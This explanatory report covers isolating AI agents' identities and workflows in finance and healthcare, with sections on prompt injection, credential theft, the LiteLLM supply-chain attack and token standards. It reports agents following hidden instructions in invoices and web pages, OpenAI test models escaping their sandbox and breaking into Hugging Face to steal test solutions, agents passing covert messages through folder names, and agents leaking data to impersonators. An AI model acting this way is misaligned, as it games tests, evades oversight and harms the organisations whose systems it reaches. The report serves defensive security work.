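# Ring-fencing AI agents in finance and healthcare: isolating identities and workflows to contain a compromise

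## What does it mean to ring-fence an AI agent?

Ring-fencing an AI agent means limiting its identity, its access and its place in a workflow, so that a compromise stays within a known boundary. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Banks and healthcare organisations use agents to handle accounts, payments and patient records, where a fault in one agent can affect everything connected to it. The term has an older meaning in banking. Since 2019, large British banks have had to keep household deposits in a legally separate company from their investment business, so that trading losses cannot reach the deposits.

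An accounts department might give one agent two jobs, reading the invoices that suppliers send to a shared mailbox and releasing payment for those that are in order. A conventional program would follow fixed rules to match each invoice to a purchase order, compare the amounts, and pay or reject it. The agent has a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps itself. It might open the mailbox, look up the supplier, write to a colleague about a discrepancy and then call the payment system, but follow different steps the next day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, treats this ability to pursue loosely specified goals as one of the features that separate agents from earlier language-model systems.

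The model only produces text. To make a payment, it writes a request in a set format, and the software around it sends that request to the payment system. The payment system requires proof that the sender is authorised, so the software attaches a credential, which is a password, key, token or other proof that gives its holder access to a system. A token is a digital pass, usually with a time limit, that sets out what its holder may do. For example, it might allow its holder to release payments of up to £5,000 until six this evening.

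The credential is tied to an identity. An identity that belongs to software rather than a person is a machine identity, and the agent in the accounts department should have one. According to HashiCorp's *Agentic runtime security*, most organisations instead let an agent act under the identity of whoever started it, so nobody can tell from the log which actions were the person's and which were the agent's. HashiCorp gives no figure for "most", and it sells software that issues credentials to machines, but the logging problem follows directly from the shared identity.

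Suppose one invoice contains white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks and the account number must be updated before payment. The model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell instructions from data. If it changes the account number, the department has suffered a prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its user. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, a vendor's article, describes a similar hypothetical case in which the permission check passes because the agent is supposed to have this access. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that has legitimate access and is tricked into using it for someone who has none.

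The harm a compromised agent can do depends on its blast radius, which is everything it can read, change or set in motion, directly or through others. For the invoice agent, that includes the mailbox, the supplier database, the account it pays from, and any person or program that acts on what it writes. These indirect effects are easy to underestimate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, whose outputs other agents gradually come to trust. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, and the audit log looks normal because a trusted identity performed every action. The attack would not require unusual techniques.

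### Three kinds of compromise

An agent is compromised when it follows someone else's instructions, when an attacker has obtained its credentials, or when it acts outside its task. These cases need separate treatment because a control that works well against one may do nothing about another.

**An agent can be steered by what it reads**, as in the doctored invoice example. In IBM's *A guide to agentic AI security*, IBM engineer Jeff Crume describes a web page with a hidden sentence telling any visiting agent to buy a certain book regardless of price, and a shopping agent obeys. The text can also come from inside the organisation. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

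In all these cases the credentials are genuine and in the right place, so stronger passwords or better token checks would not help. Filters that look for suspicious instructions catch some attacks, and the agencies recommend them but describe input controls as only a partial mitigation. The most important control is to limit what the agent can do after it reads something untrustworthy. An agent that reads invoices but cannot edit bank details or release money may still follow the instructions hidden in white text, but the worst result is a false entry that someone else has a chance to catch.

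An attacker who steals an agent's key can use it from their own machine, without having to manipulate the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners attribute this kind of theft to keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. They also note that an attacker operating under a trusted agent's identity bypasses its behavioural guardrails. Careful training and instructions don't prevent this misuse, because the attacker is using the key without the agent.

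In March 2026, attackers used LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to about 100 AI services, to spread infostealers, which are programs that collect secrets from the machines they infect. LiteLLM has an estimated 3.4 million downloads a day. The hackers claimed to have affected hundreds of thousands of devices, according to the episode notes for IBM's podcast *RSA recap, the LiteLLM breach, and the quest to fix AI* (2026).

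The useful limits here apply to the credential, which should expire soon, grant very little access and work for only one agent. Better still, a separate program called a credential proxy can keep the secrets and add them to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees them. Neither measure would have protected the accounts department from the doctored invoice. A ten-minute expiry seriously hinders a thief, but an agent can obey a hidden instruction within seconds, and a proxy would have attached a valid credential to the fraudulent payment too.

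The two kinds of compromise can also combine. A hidden instruction may tell the agent to send its keys to an outside address. An egress allowlist, which specifies the only outside addresses the agent's machine may contact, blocks sending the keys directly to an unlisted address, but it doesn't block any route through a listed one.

An AI agent can exceed its task with no attacker involved. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about a personal AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant booked places beyond the period the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. The directorate classes this as specification gaming, which means achieving an objective by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. An invoice agent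 told to clear the backlog by Friday could do the same by approving invoices it had not matched to any purchase order.

More capable systems have gone much further. In 2026 experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at other organisations. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) traces new restrictions at American banks to those incidents. Evidence from banks themselves is thinner. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* relays an Axios report that some outside agents, using customers' own passwords to work in their accounts, appeared to act independently of instructions. The Axios report relies on anonymous sources and establishes no financial losses, and Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had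 seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The report also says banks struggle to distinguish an agent that follows its user from one that has exceeded its authority, so the true number of cases is hard to know.

When an agent overreaches, there may be no malicious text to filter or thief to lock out. The owner therefore has to decide, outside the model, which actions the agent can take, how large they can be, which need a person's approval, and how long the agent can run. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when human approval is necessary. One of the unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters said some banks have started to limit how long their agents can run and to block their access to passwords and records.

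### Isolating the identity and isolating the workflow

Jake Lundberg, field chief technology officer at HashiCorp, said on the 1 April 2026 episode of IBM's Security Intelligence podcast that he works with companies to "ring-fence their identities and their workflows". IBM's *The identity problem at the heart of agentic AI security* quotes the remark. Many of the clients he meets do not have a good grasp of which identities exist in their systems, and some cannot show that those identities do what they should.

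Both companies sell products for this purpose. IBM's article recommends IBM Verify for human identities and HashiCorp's Vault for those of agents. It also cites a finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the share among organisations that had no incident, this finding cannot show that the missing controls made the difference. The formulation has better support from the six government agencies, which have no product to promote and recommend much the same: a distinct identity for each agent, minimal permissions, separate agents for separate functions, and strict controls on the handoffs between them.

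Isolating the identity determines what the agent may access. Under the rule of least privilege, an identity gets only the access its task needs. Designers easily break this rule, often for convenience. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mention a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asks, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege also applies to how long access lasts. IBM describes just-in-time provisioning, in which an agent receives a credential when it needs one and holds it only briefly. The invoice agent could then open one mailbox and look up suppliers, but would have no standing access to payroll or the contracts archive.

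The timing of permission checks also matters. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent has its access approved once, at start-up, and keeps relying on that approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components. The attacker then uses the compromised agent to get into neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, which security specialists call lateral movement. Checking permission at each request would have given the organisation a chance to refuse, and stronger separation between the agents would have reduced the number the attacker could reach.

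Yet an accounts department could follow least privilege fully and still lose its money to the white text, because an agent that reads and pays invoices needs access to both the mailbox and the payment system. Since the flaw is in the task itself, isolating the workflow means controlling what an agent may trigger and who may trigger it. The department might divide the work so that whatever reads the invoices cannot also pay them. It would also restrict who can give the agent work. The update agent that wiped the firewall logs had too much access, but it also accepted instructions from someone outside the privileged IT group.

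Incoming requests become harder to control as agents multiply. A person can delegate authority to an agent, or one agent to another, and after several such steps the last agent may be acting for someone it has no record of. HashiCorp reports that in most environments nobody has a clear view of the whole chain, and that organisations respond by granting enough permissions to cover anything the agents might need, which enlarges the blast radius. Many systems use an orchestrator, software that assigns work to agents and passes results between them. The organisation can check requests there, but a compromise of the orchestrator itself would be unusually serious.

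Isolating an agent's identity and isolating its workflow support each other when something goes wrong. A kill switch disconnects an agent from other systems at once. If the agent has its own identity and a defined place in the workflow, the operator can cut off that agent alone and know which work will stop. Disabling an account that the agent shares with a dozen other programs stops all of them, so staff will hesitate to do it. Lundberg also stresses being able to create and change identities quickly after a failure.

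### Why the stakes are higher in finance and healthcare

Lundberg considers ring-fencing particularly important in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare, because their data are highly sensitive and a small compromise can grow quickly when an agent acts fast and autonomously.

Money is hard to get back once it has been sent. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They infected an employee's computer through a fake job interview, then used it and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In the final stage, according to Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*, more than 233 million units of the currency XRP left five wallets in four minutes, and the thieves could still move funds after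 the exchange had halted withdrawals. By 3 November Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, less than half of what was taken. People rather than an AI agent carried out this theft, and an ordinary bank can sometimes recall a transfer where a cryptocurrency exchange cannot. But the case shows how little time a defender may have once payments begin.

Confidential records raise a different difficulty because no one can make a leaked diagnosis private again, whereas a bank can replace a leaked card number. Changes to a record may be worse than leaks. If an agent that files referral letters also has permission to edit a patient's allergy list, a hidden instruction in one letter could lead to a harmful prescription, and the prescribing clinician would have no reason to doubt the list.

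Both sectors must also be able to attribute every action to someone. According to HashiCorp, auditors and regulators ask who approved an action, which agent carried it out, and on what authority. *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a Reuters report printed in Hindustan Times, cites one source as saying that banks need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved. A shared identity makes these questions nearly impossible to answer, so isolation is useful even if there is never an attack.

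Finally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can act faster than people can monitor them. A supervisor who reads the invoice agent's log each morning sees payments only after they have gone out, so the boundary has to work without waiting for human review.

The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Many institutions have not accepted this advice. Hindustan Times reports that all the major American banks already deploy agents in areas that include payments, transactions and wealth management. None had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face when the report appeared in November 2026. Still, these banks are relying on isolation to make safe a use of agents that the agencies advise against for now.

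## How does one compromised agent lead to a wider breach?

A breach can spread beyond one compromised agent in four main ways. The agent's machine may hold credentials for other systems. The agent may have more privilege than its task needs, because it inherited the access of a user or a tool. Other agents may act on its messages without checking them. And many agents may depend on the same software, so an attacker who corrupts it reaches all of them. Incidents often combine several of these routes, but different controls work against each.

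### Credentials on the compromised machine

Software usually keeps the credentials it needs, such as a database password, in a settings file or in memory on the machine where it runs. Anyone who can run commands on that machine can usually read them. If those credentials give access to a second machine that has credentials of its own, the intruder can repeat the process there and spread the breach without having to find a new flaw each time.

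One breach documented in detail took place in July 2026, when AI models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Here the AI agents were the intruders, and they first got into the company through an ordinary data-processing program. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to write a working attack on vulnerable software, on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since no model has ever solved 198 of the 898, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents got out through an internal service and looked for the answers elsewhere. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test by stealing its solutions.

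The agents uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face worker, one of many identical programs that process users' datasets, run their commands. On 11 July they used one worker's access to take full control of the server it ran on. They also collected credentials for cloud services and for Hugging Face's clusters, which are groups of servers managed as a unit. Late that evening they read a connector's secret credential and used it to list about 54 destinations. The connector was a shared tool for managing access to the clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) traces its power to a set-up error that had placed its account in the group with the highest administrator rights in several clusters. OpenAI reports that the agents went from one worker to administrator-level access across multiple clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran commands on 41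 workers in all.

The agents also found two keys that widened their access. One was for the company's private network and put 181 enrolled devices within their reach, by noze's count. The other was a signing key, which a system uses to mark its tokens as genuine, so the agents could make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

Narrower credentials limited at least one agent in the same incident. This agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, got temporary credentials from a different worker. According to OpenAI, it could look up that worker and its server, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

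Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The early ones were part of the escape from OpenAI's test environment and of reconnaissance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents spent about two and a half days inside the company, rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). These failures did little to slow the agents, because they could try another approach far faster than a person could.

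The agents found the test solutions they were looking for. They downloaded four private code repositories, and noze lists five datasets of solutions among the material they reached. They read an internal database but did not change it. They also proposed a change to a private code repository, but the change was never included in a release. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and a check of the company's published software found it clean. The effect on customers is less clear. noze reads the company's later timeline as ruling out any effect on customer data, but OpenAI describes an agent using a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account.

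Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. According to its disclosure of 16 July, the connection between several alerts exposed the compromise. But according to noze's summary of the company's fuller timeline, several tools had raised alerts during the attack, and nobody had given them enough priority or connected them in time. Even afterwards it was hard to tell which credentials to replace, because the agents had encoded their traffic and a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

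Hugging Face still did not know whose agents had attacked it when it published the disclosure. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI had seen an earlier sign on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

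The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence that a bank's invoice agent will start breaking into other systems by itself. It happened outside finance and healthcare, and OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The model behind most of the intrusion was a research prototype trained to be persistent. In OpenAI's later experiments, the instructions and software it uses for its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

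The intruder's path inside Hugging Face is relevant to finance and healthcare because a human intruder could have followed it too. An agent that opens suppliers' invoices or patients' referral letters is in much the same position as a worker that opens files from strangers. If the agent's machine also holds a key to the payment system or the records archive, whoever takes over the machine has that key.

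### Privilege inherited from a user or a tool

An intruder does not need to search for more credentials if the agent already has too much access. In the scenario by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker controls a procurement agent through a minor tool. The organisation had given the agent broad access to avoid friction, and had reviewed its permissions only once, when it first deployed the agent.

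The attacker inherits the agent's privileges because tools return their results to the model as text, which can contain instructions. A tool that looks up delivery dates might have no access to payments, but if its answer includes an instruction to approve an invoice, the agent may carry it out with its own rights. An attacker who controls only the agent's least protected tool can therefore have as much power as the agent. The agencies warn that a compromised agent can similarly affect any agent that fully trusts it.

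Agents inherit access from people even more easily. A finance manager may be allowed to open the payroll archive but rarely do so. An agent running under the manager's account has the same access, and a hidden instruction can lead it to use that access at once. Default settings can give an agent this kind of access without anyone choosing it. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging services and to a computer's files and commands. An OpenClaw agent installed on a personal machine can by default access all the files, credentials and services on it (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026).

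The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their guidance on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories:

- Privilege risks come from access that is too broad, and from stolen or faked identities.
- Design and configuration risks come from insecure choices in building the system, such as poor separation between agents or outside components that nobody has vetted.
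- Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in a way its owner did not intend. An agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might switch off security updates, because they require a restart.
- Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world, through which one error can set off others.
- Accountability risks concern the difficulty of finding out what happened. If several agents each handle part of a payment approval, no single log may explain why they approved the wrong one.

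The categories overlap considerably. The agencies present the procurement agent as a privilege risk, but its breach also depends on a poor deployment decision, other agents' trust and logs that look legitimate. The agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario, so the guidance helps readers see how a breach might develop but gives no estimate of how often breaches happen.

Their advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks makes sense because an agent with little access has little to pass on. They also suggest that an organisation consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process before giving it to an agent. And they recommend controls that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities by itself. But a task can become riskier even if the agent doesn't change. In the scenario, other agents gradually come to rely on the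 procurement agent without anyone deciding that they should.

### Agents that trust other agents' messages

A model receives messages from other agents as text, just as it receives invoices. It may be more likely to trust a message than an invoice, because the message comes from a known agent and usually contains nothing that looks like an attack. Suppose one agent reads invoices and another pays them. The first reads a hidden line in an invoice that gives a new account number, and reports that the supplier has changed banks. The second receives only this ordinary update, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect, and the agent sends the payment to the new account with a valid credential.

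*Agents of Chaos* is a live test of how agents behave among people and other agents. Shapira and colleagues ran each OpenClaw agent on its own virtual machine and gave the agents email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. Some agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and others used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The study presents eleven case studies, one of which the team carried out after the two weeks ended.

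The agents often followed instructions from people who had no authority over them. One researcher told an agent that he was short of time and asked for a list of all emails since the previous day. The agent gave him 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text, it gave him the contents of nine emails unrelated to him. Another agent managed a mailbox in which the team had planted invented personal details. It refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but disclosed it, along with a bank account number and medical details, when a researcher asked for the full emails.

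Impersonating an agent's owner also worked. A researcher changed his Discord display name to the owner's. The agent noticed this in the channel where they had already been talking, because his account number didn't match the owner's. But in a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted him as the owner. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files at his request.

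Unsafe practices also passed from agent to agent. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to co-write rules for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text, and he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these, Ash tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also removed members from the server because the document listed them as banned. When other agents asked about the rules, Ash sent them the link, although nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the attacker's control to a second agent. They document how the rules spread, but they don't document any harmful act by the agent that received them.

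Separate virtual machines did not stop this, because the link travelled through a chat channel the agents were meant to use. The channel also had benefits. One agent taught another how to download research papers and, in another case, warned it that a researcher's requests looked manipulative. The second agent then became more cautious. An agent also refused to spread a malicious broadcast, even when the researcher disguised it in different ways. Cutting all contact between agents would block such warnings along with the harmful messages.

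The study was designed to find out whether such failures happen at all, so it gives no failure rates. Its agents could also run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions, which a bank would hardly allow. A bank therefore can't use the results to estimate how likely its own agents are to fail in this way. But to spread the rules, an agent only needed to be able to read a document and send a link, and many business agents can do both.

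Agents can also communicate through channels that no one designed, so an organisation that controls every official handoff between its agents may still have missed a place where they can all write. In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment began to leave notes for one another in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI restricted the store on 5 and 6 July after an outage, but by 8 July agents had found a way to write messages in folder names. Two days later, one agent posted 14 Hugging Face users' credentials there, which it had found in a public dataset, making them available to agents in later test runs. During the intrusion, an agent in one run used a Hugging Face credential that an agent in another run had stolen.

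### Software that many agents share

Agents that have separate identities and machines and never exchange messages can still depend on the same software. Developers build agents from existing packages, which rely on other packages. Installation tools fetch all of them automatically, often in the newest version. If an attacker inserts malicious code into one widely used package, the code runs inside every program that installs the package, with that program's access.

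The theft of credentials through LiteLLM in March 2026 began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software before release. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and through it they obtained a token for publishing on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they seem to have bypassed the normal release process and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI on 24 March. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

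PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes malware in the LiteLLM package that ran on installation and sent credentials and sensitive files to an outside address. It searched for cloud keys, database passwords and cluster access tokens. Some victims may never have chosen LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and orchestration tools can install it as a dependency. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to clusters. A single bad package could therefore start the same kind of credential chain that the agents later followed at Hugging Face.

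Datadog Security Labs places the LiteLLM attack in a longer campaign that had already hit Trivy and several other software projects, and that reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days later. The attackers used credentials stolen from one project to get into the next. Luck played a large part in the discovery, because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro (2026) believes that better-written code would have gone unnoticed.

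Estimates of the damage vary widely. heise online's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026) reports the security company Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day, which measures the package's normal popularity, not the number of victims. LiteLLM's own statement gives no download count. The sources also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert for the English health service, reports that PyPI blocked them only after three hours.

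At Snyk's average rate, programs would download LiteLLM about 94,000 times in 40 minutes and 425,000 times in three hours. The number of infected machines was probably well below either figure, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many request a fixed older version. The attackers' claim of hundreds of thousands of devices would require the longer period and very few repeat downloads.

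Shared software was also a weak point in OpenAI's test environment. Many test runs shared one Artifactory store and, until early July, one credential for it. In June, agents exploited a flaw in the store to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's. In July, one agent replaced a trusted program in the store with its own version, which any machine that fetched the program would have run. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

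### What narrower credentials would have stopped

Narrower credentials would have made a large difference at Hugging Face. The agents gained the most from a connector with administrator rights it should not have had, while the agent with limited temporary credentials could not get the cluster's secrets. Short token lifetimes would have helped less once the agents had the signing key, because they could make a new token whenever one expired. Narrow permissions also do not prevent an intruder from exploiting flaws in the software that enforces them. After the incident, OpenAI still considers least privilege and separation vital, but warns against treating any single control as fully reliable.

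The procurement agent's breach depends on excess privilege, so least privilege addresses it directly. If the agent could draft a contract change but not approve a payment, an attacker who took over its tool could not approve one either. But if the organisation wants one agent to negotiate with suppliers, amend contracts and pay, the task requires broad access, as the invoice agent's did.

Narrower credentials can only reduce the damage at the end of the chain when agents wrongly trust each other. Ash could remove people from the Discord server because it had permission to, and without that permission the false list of banned members would have been harmless. But no sensible restriction on credentials would have stopped Ash from passing on the link. The agent that disclosed 124 email records was likewise using access it needed to manage the mailbox, but it had no reliable way to tell who was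 entitled to ask for them.

When a compromise spreads through shared software, the benefit of narrower credentials depends on whose credentials are narrowed. Stricter control of publishing rights might have kept the malicious versions off PyPI. After its own compromise, Telnyx switched to a publishing method that needs no long-lived credentials, according to Akamai (2026). Narrower credentials at the organisations that installed LiteLLM would have made each theft less valuable, but the malware would still have run on every affected machine and taken whatever it found. Giving each agent a separate identity would not have prevented that, since all of them would have installed the same package. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image were unaffected because it specifies exact versions of its components and so did not fetch the new release.

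## How can an agent have its own identity and only the access its task needs?

Narrower credentials would have limited several of the breaches described so far, and organisations can already issue them. An organisation can give each agent its own identity, let a person delegate part of their authority to it, and issue a token that covers one task and expires within minutes. Engineers designed most of the standards for doing this with ordinary programs in mind, so the open questions are mainly about how well they fit software that chooses its own steps.

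### What goes wrong with borrowed logins and shared keys

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it access that already exists. *Back to the Future*, a post published on 27 August 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises four common ways of doing this and describes them as the same problems that have troubled identity management for decades.

Many people give an agent their own password, so nobody can tell its actions from theirs in the logs. NIST considers this particularly serious for payments and health information, which require non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that whoever authorised an action can't later deny it. If an agent releases a payment under a finance manager's login, neither she nor the bank can prove whether she approved it. The agent also inherits her access. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department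 of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*.

Developers often give an agent an API key instead, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service. The key doesn't prove who is sending it, and it gives broad access to the service with no finer limits. A bearer token can carry some limits, but it works for whoever presents it, so a thief can use it just as easily. NIST notes that organisations often leave both credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs.

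Replacing old keys with modern tokens does not solve the problem if the tokens still grant too much access. Companies commonly assign access by job role, and employees accumulate rights over the years. NIST warns that an agent with such broad access could delete an entire dataset. It adds that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a software flaw or find an orphaned credential, which still works though nobody manages it.

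The fourth practice is to run the agent on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account. Developers like the convenience, but the agent can impersonate the user, and the organisation has no central list of the agents it is running. NIST expects people to keep using local agents anyway, and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where an agent can run commands without affecting the rest.

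Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), an interview with Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends giving every agent its own identity. An agent that does a job for the business has permissions for that job. When an agent does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, so the agent can do only what both of them may do, and the logs show both names. Thakker's example of a business agent is one that sorts support tickets, which can read the whole queue but change only labels and routing. An agent that alters an engineer's servers belongs to the personal type. It may propose a change, but applying it requires a separate permission and the same review as an engineer's own change.

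The rule works for agents that an organisation runs itself. NIST is less optimistic about agents that customers bring, because a bank doesn't control their identities and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is exploring ways to give agents credentials linked to their users, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

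### Identifying the program that asks

Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's AI agent to summarise one patient's record before an appointment. The hospital's systems must identify the program making the request before they can determine what the agent may read. Giving the agent a password would bring back the original problem, because the agent would have to store it somewhere.

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) avoids the stored password. It identifies a workload, meaning a running copy of a program, by how and where it runs. In SPIRE, a widely used implementation, a helper program on each server checks these details. When the agent starts and requests an identity, the helper uses the operating system to find out which account is running the agent and from which program file. If these details match an entry that an administrator registered in advance, the agent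 receives a signed certificate containing its name, along with the matching private key. The certificate usually lasts about an hour, and the helper renews it automatically.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for NIST's project on agent identity, lists SPIFFE as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE verifies which program is running, but not what the model has read. An agent that has just read a hidden instruction in a referral letter is still the same program on the same server, so it keeps its certificate.

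Two agents that run inside one program would also share an identity, so the hospital could not treat them differently. In comments to NIST, Spruce Systems (2026), which sells digital identity software, proposed giving every agent a unique identifier and attaching its identity and permitted capabilities to the environment where it runs.

### Delegating a person's authority

The certificate proves that the request comes from the summary agent, but it doesn't give the agent the right to see any patient's records. That right has to come from the doctor. OAuth 2.0 is the usual standard for delegating access online. It lets a person give a program limited access, such as permission to read their online calendar, without revealing a password. The person signs in to a central service, called an authorisation server, and approves the access the program has asked for. The server then gives the program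 a token, which the program presents to the system that holds the data.

The doctor has already signed in to the hospital's software, which holds a token in her name. If the agent used that token, its requests to the records system would carry only the doctor's identity. Token Exchange, an extension of OAuth, solves this. The software around the model sends the authorisation server the doctor's token and the agent's own proof of identity, and receives a new token. The new token can name both the doctor, as the subject for whom the agent is working, and the agent, as the actor.

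Token Exchange also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the doctor and the records system can't detect that an agent took part. An organisation can therefore follow the standard and still lose track of whether the doctor or an agent acted.

The authorisation server is also a natural place to apply Thakker's rule. The doctor is allowed to prescribe drugs, but the new token can't include that right unless the hospital has also given it to the summary agent. An agent registered to read every record in cardiology still can't read those of a patient this doctor isn't allowed to see. The hospital has to set up this policy itself, because Token Exchange does not impose it.

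### Narrowing the token to one record

Basic OAuth describes a permission with a short label called a scope, such as "read records". Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that such labels are too coarse for a request like a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard adds a structured description, which can specify the actions, the types of data, the individual record and the system where the token is valid. For a payment, it can also include the amount, currency, payee and account number.

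In one of their examples, a program needs a medical record but doesn't know the record number, so it asks for read access without specifying which one. The user then selects a record, and the authorisation server adds the patient's identifier to the permission when it issues the token. This order suits an AI agent well because a person, rather than the model, chooses the patient.

A simplified token for the doctor's request, adapted from that example, might look like this:

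| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Hospital authorisation server | The service that created and signed the token |
| Subject | Dr Shah | The person for whom the agent is working |
| Actor | Record-summary agent | The agent that makes the request |
| Audience | Patient-records system | The only system that should accept the token |
| Expiry | 14:05 | The time after which the token stops working, here five minutes after issue |
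| Transaction | 7F3C-19 | A number that links the log entries for this request |
| Type | Medical record | The kind of permission, which determines what the next three fields may contain |
| Actions | Read | What the agent may do; it can't edit or delete |
| Data types | Observations, appointments | The parts of the record it may read |
| Identifier | Patient 541235 | The one patient whose record it may read |
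| Key fingerprint | 9b:41:e0 | A link to a private key that only the agent's software holds |

The authorisation server signs the whole token, so changing any field invalidates the signature. When the agent requests the record, the records system checks the signature, audience and expiry time, then compares the request with the permitted actions and patient number. If a hidden instruction makes the agent request another patient's record, the records system rejects the request. A token for the invoice agent could work the same way, with one supplier's number as the identifier and no permission to edit bank details.

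This protection works only if the records system makes the comparison. An older system that only checks whether a token is genuine would let the agent read any record.

Designers can also grant too much access by accident, because the standard applies every action in a permission to every data type in it. If one permission in a token lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos", the token's holder can read and change both contacts and photos. A program that should only read contacts and only change photos needs two separate permissions.

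There is also no standard way to compare two permissions and decide which grants less, because the meaning of their fields depends on the system. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others. An authorisation server therefore needs a rule for each type of permission before it can ensure that an agent passes on only part of its own access.

Detailed tokens are themselves sensitive. The medical example from Lodderstedt and colleagues includes a sensitivity label for HIV, so someone who found a copy of the token in a log could infer a patient's diagnosis. The standard requires software designers to prevent such leaks.

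### Handing the task on

The summary agent may call a service that fetches test results, which may call another that looks up reference ranges. If each program forwarded the agent's access token to the next, an intruder could steal it at any point in the chain. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a separate token for work inside a trust domain, a group of systems that share security controls, such as a hospital's internal network.

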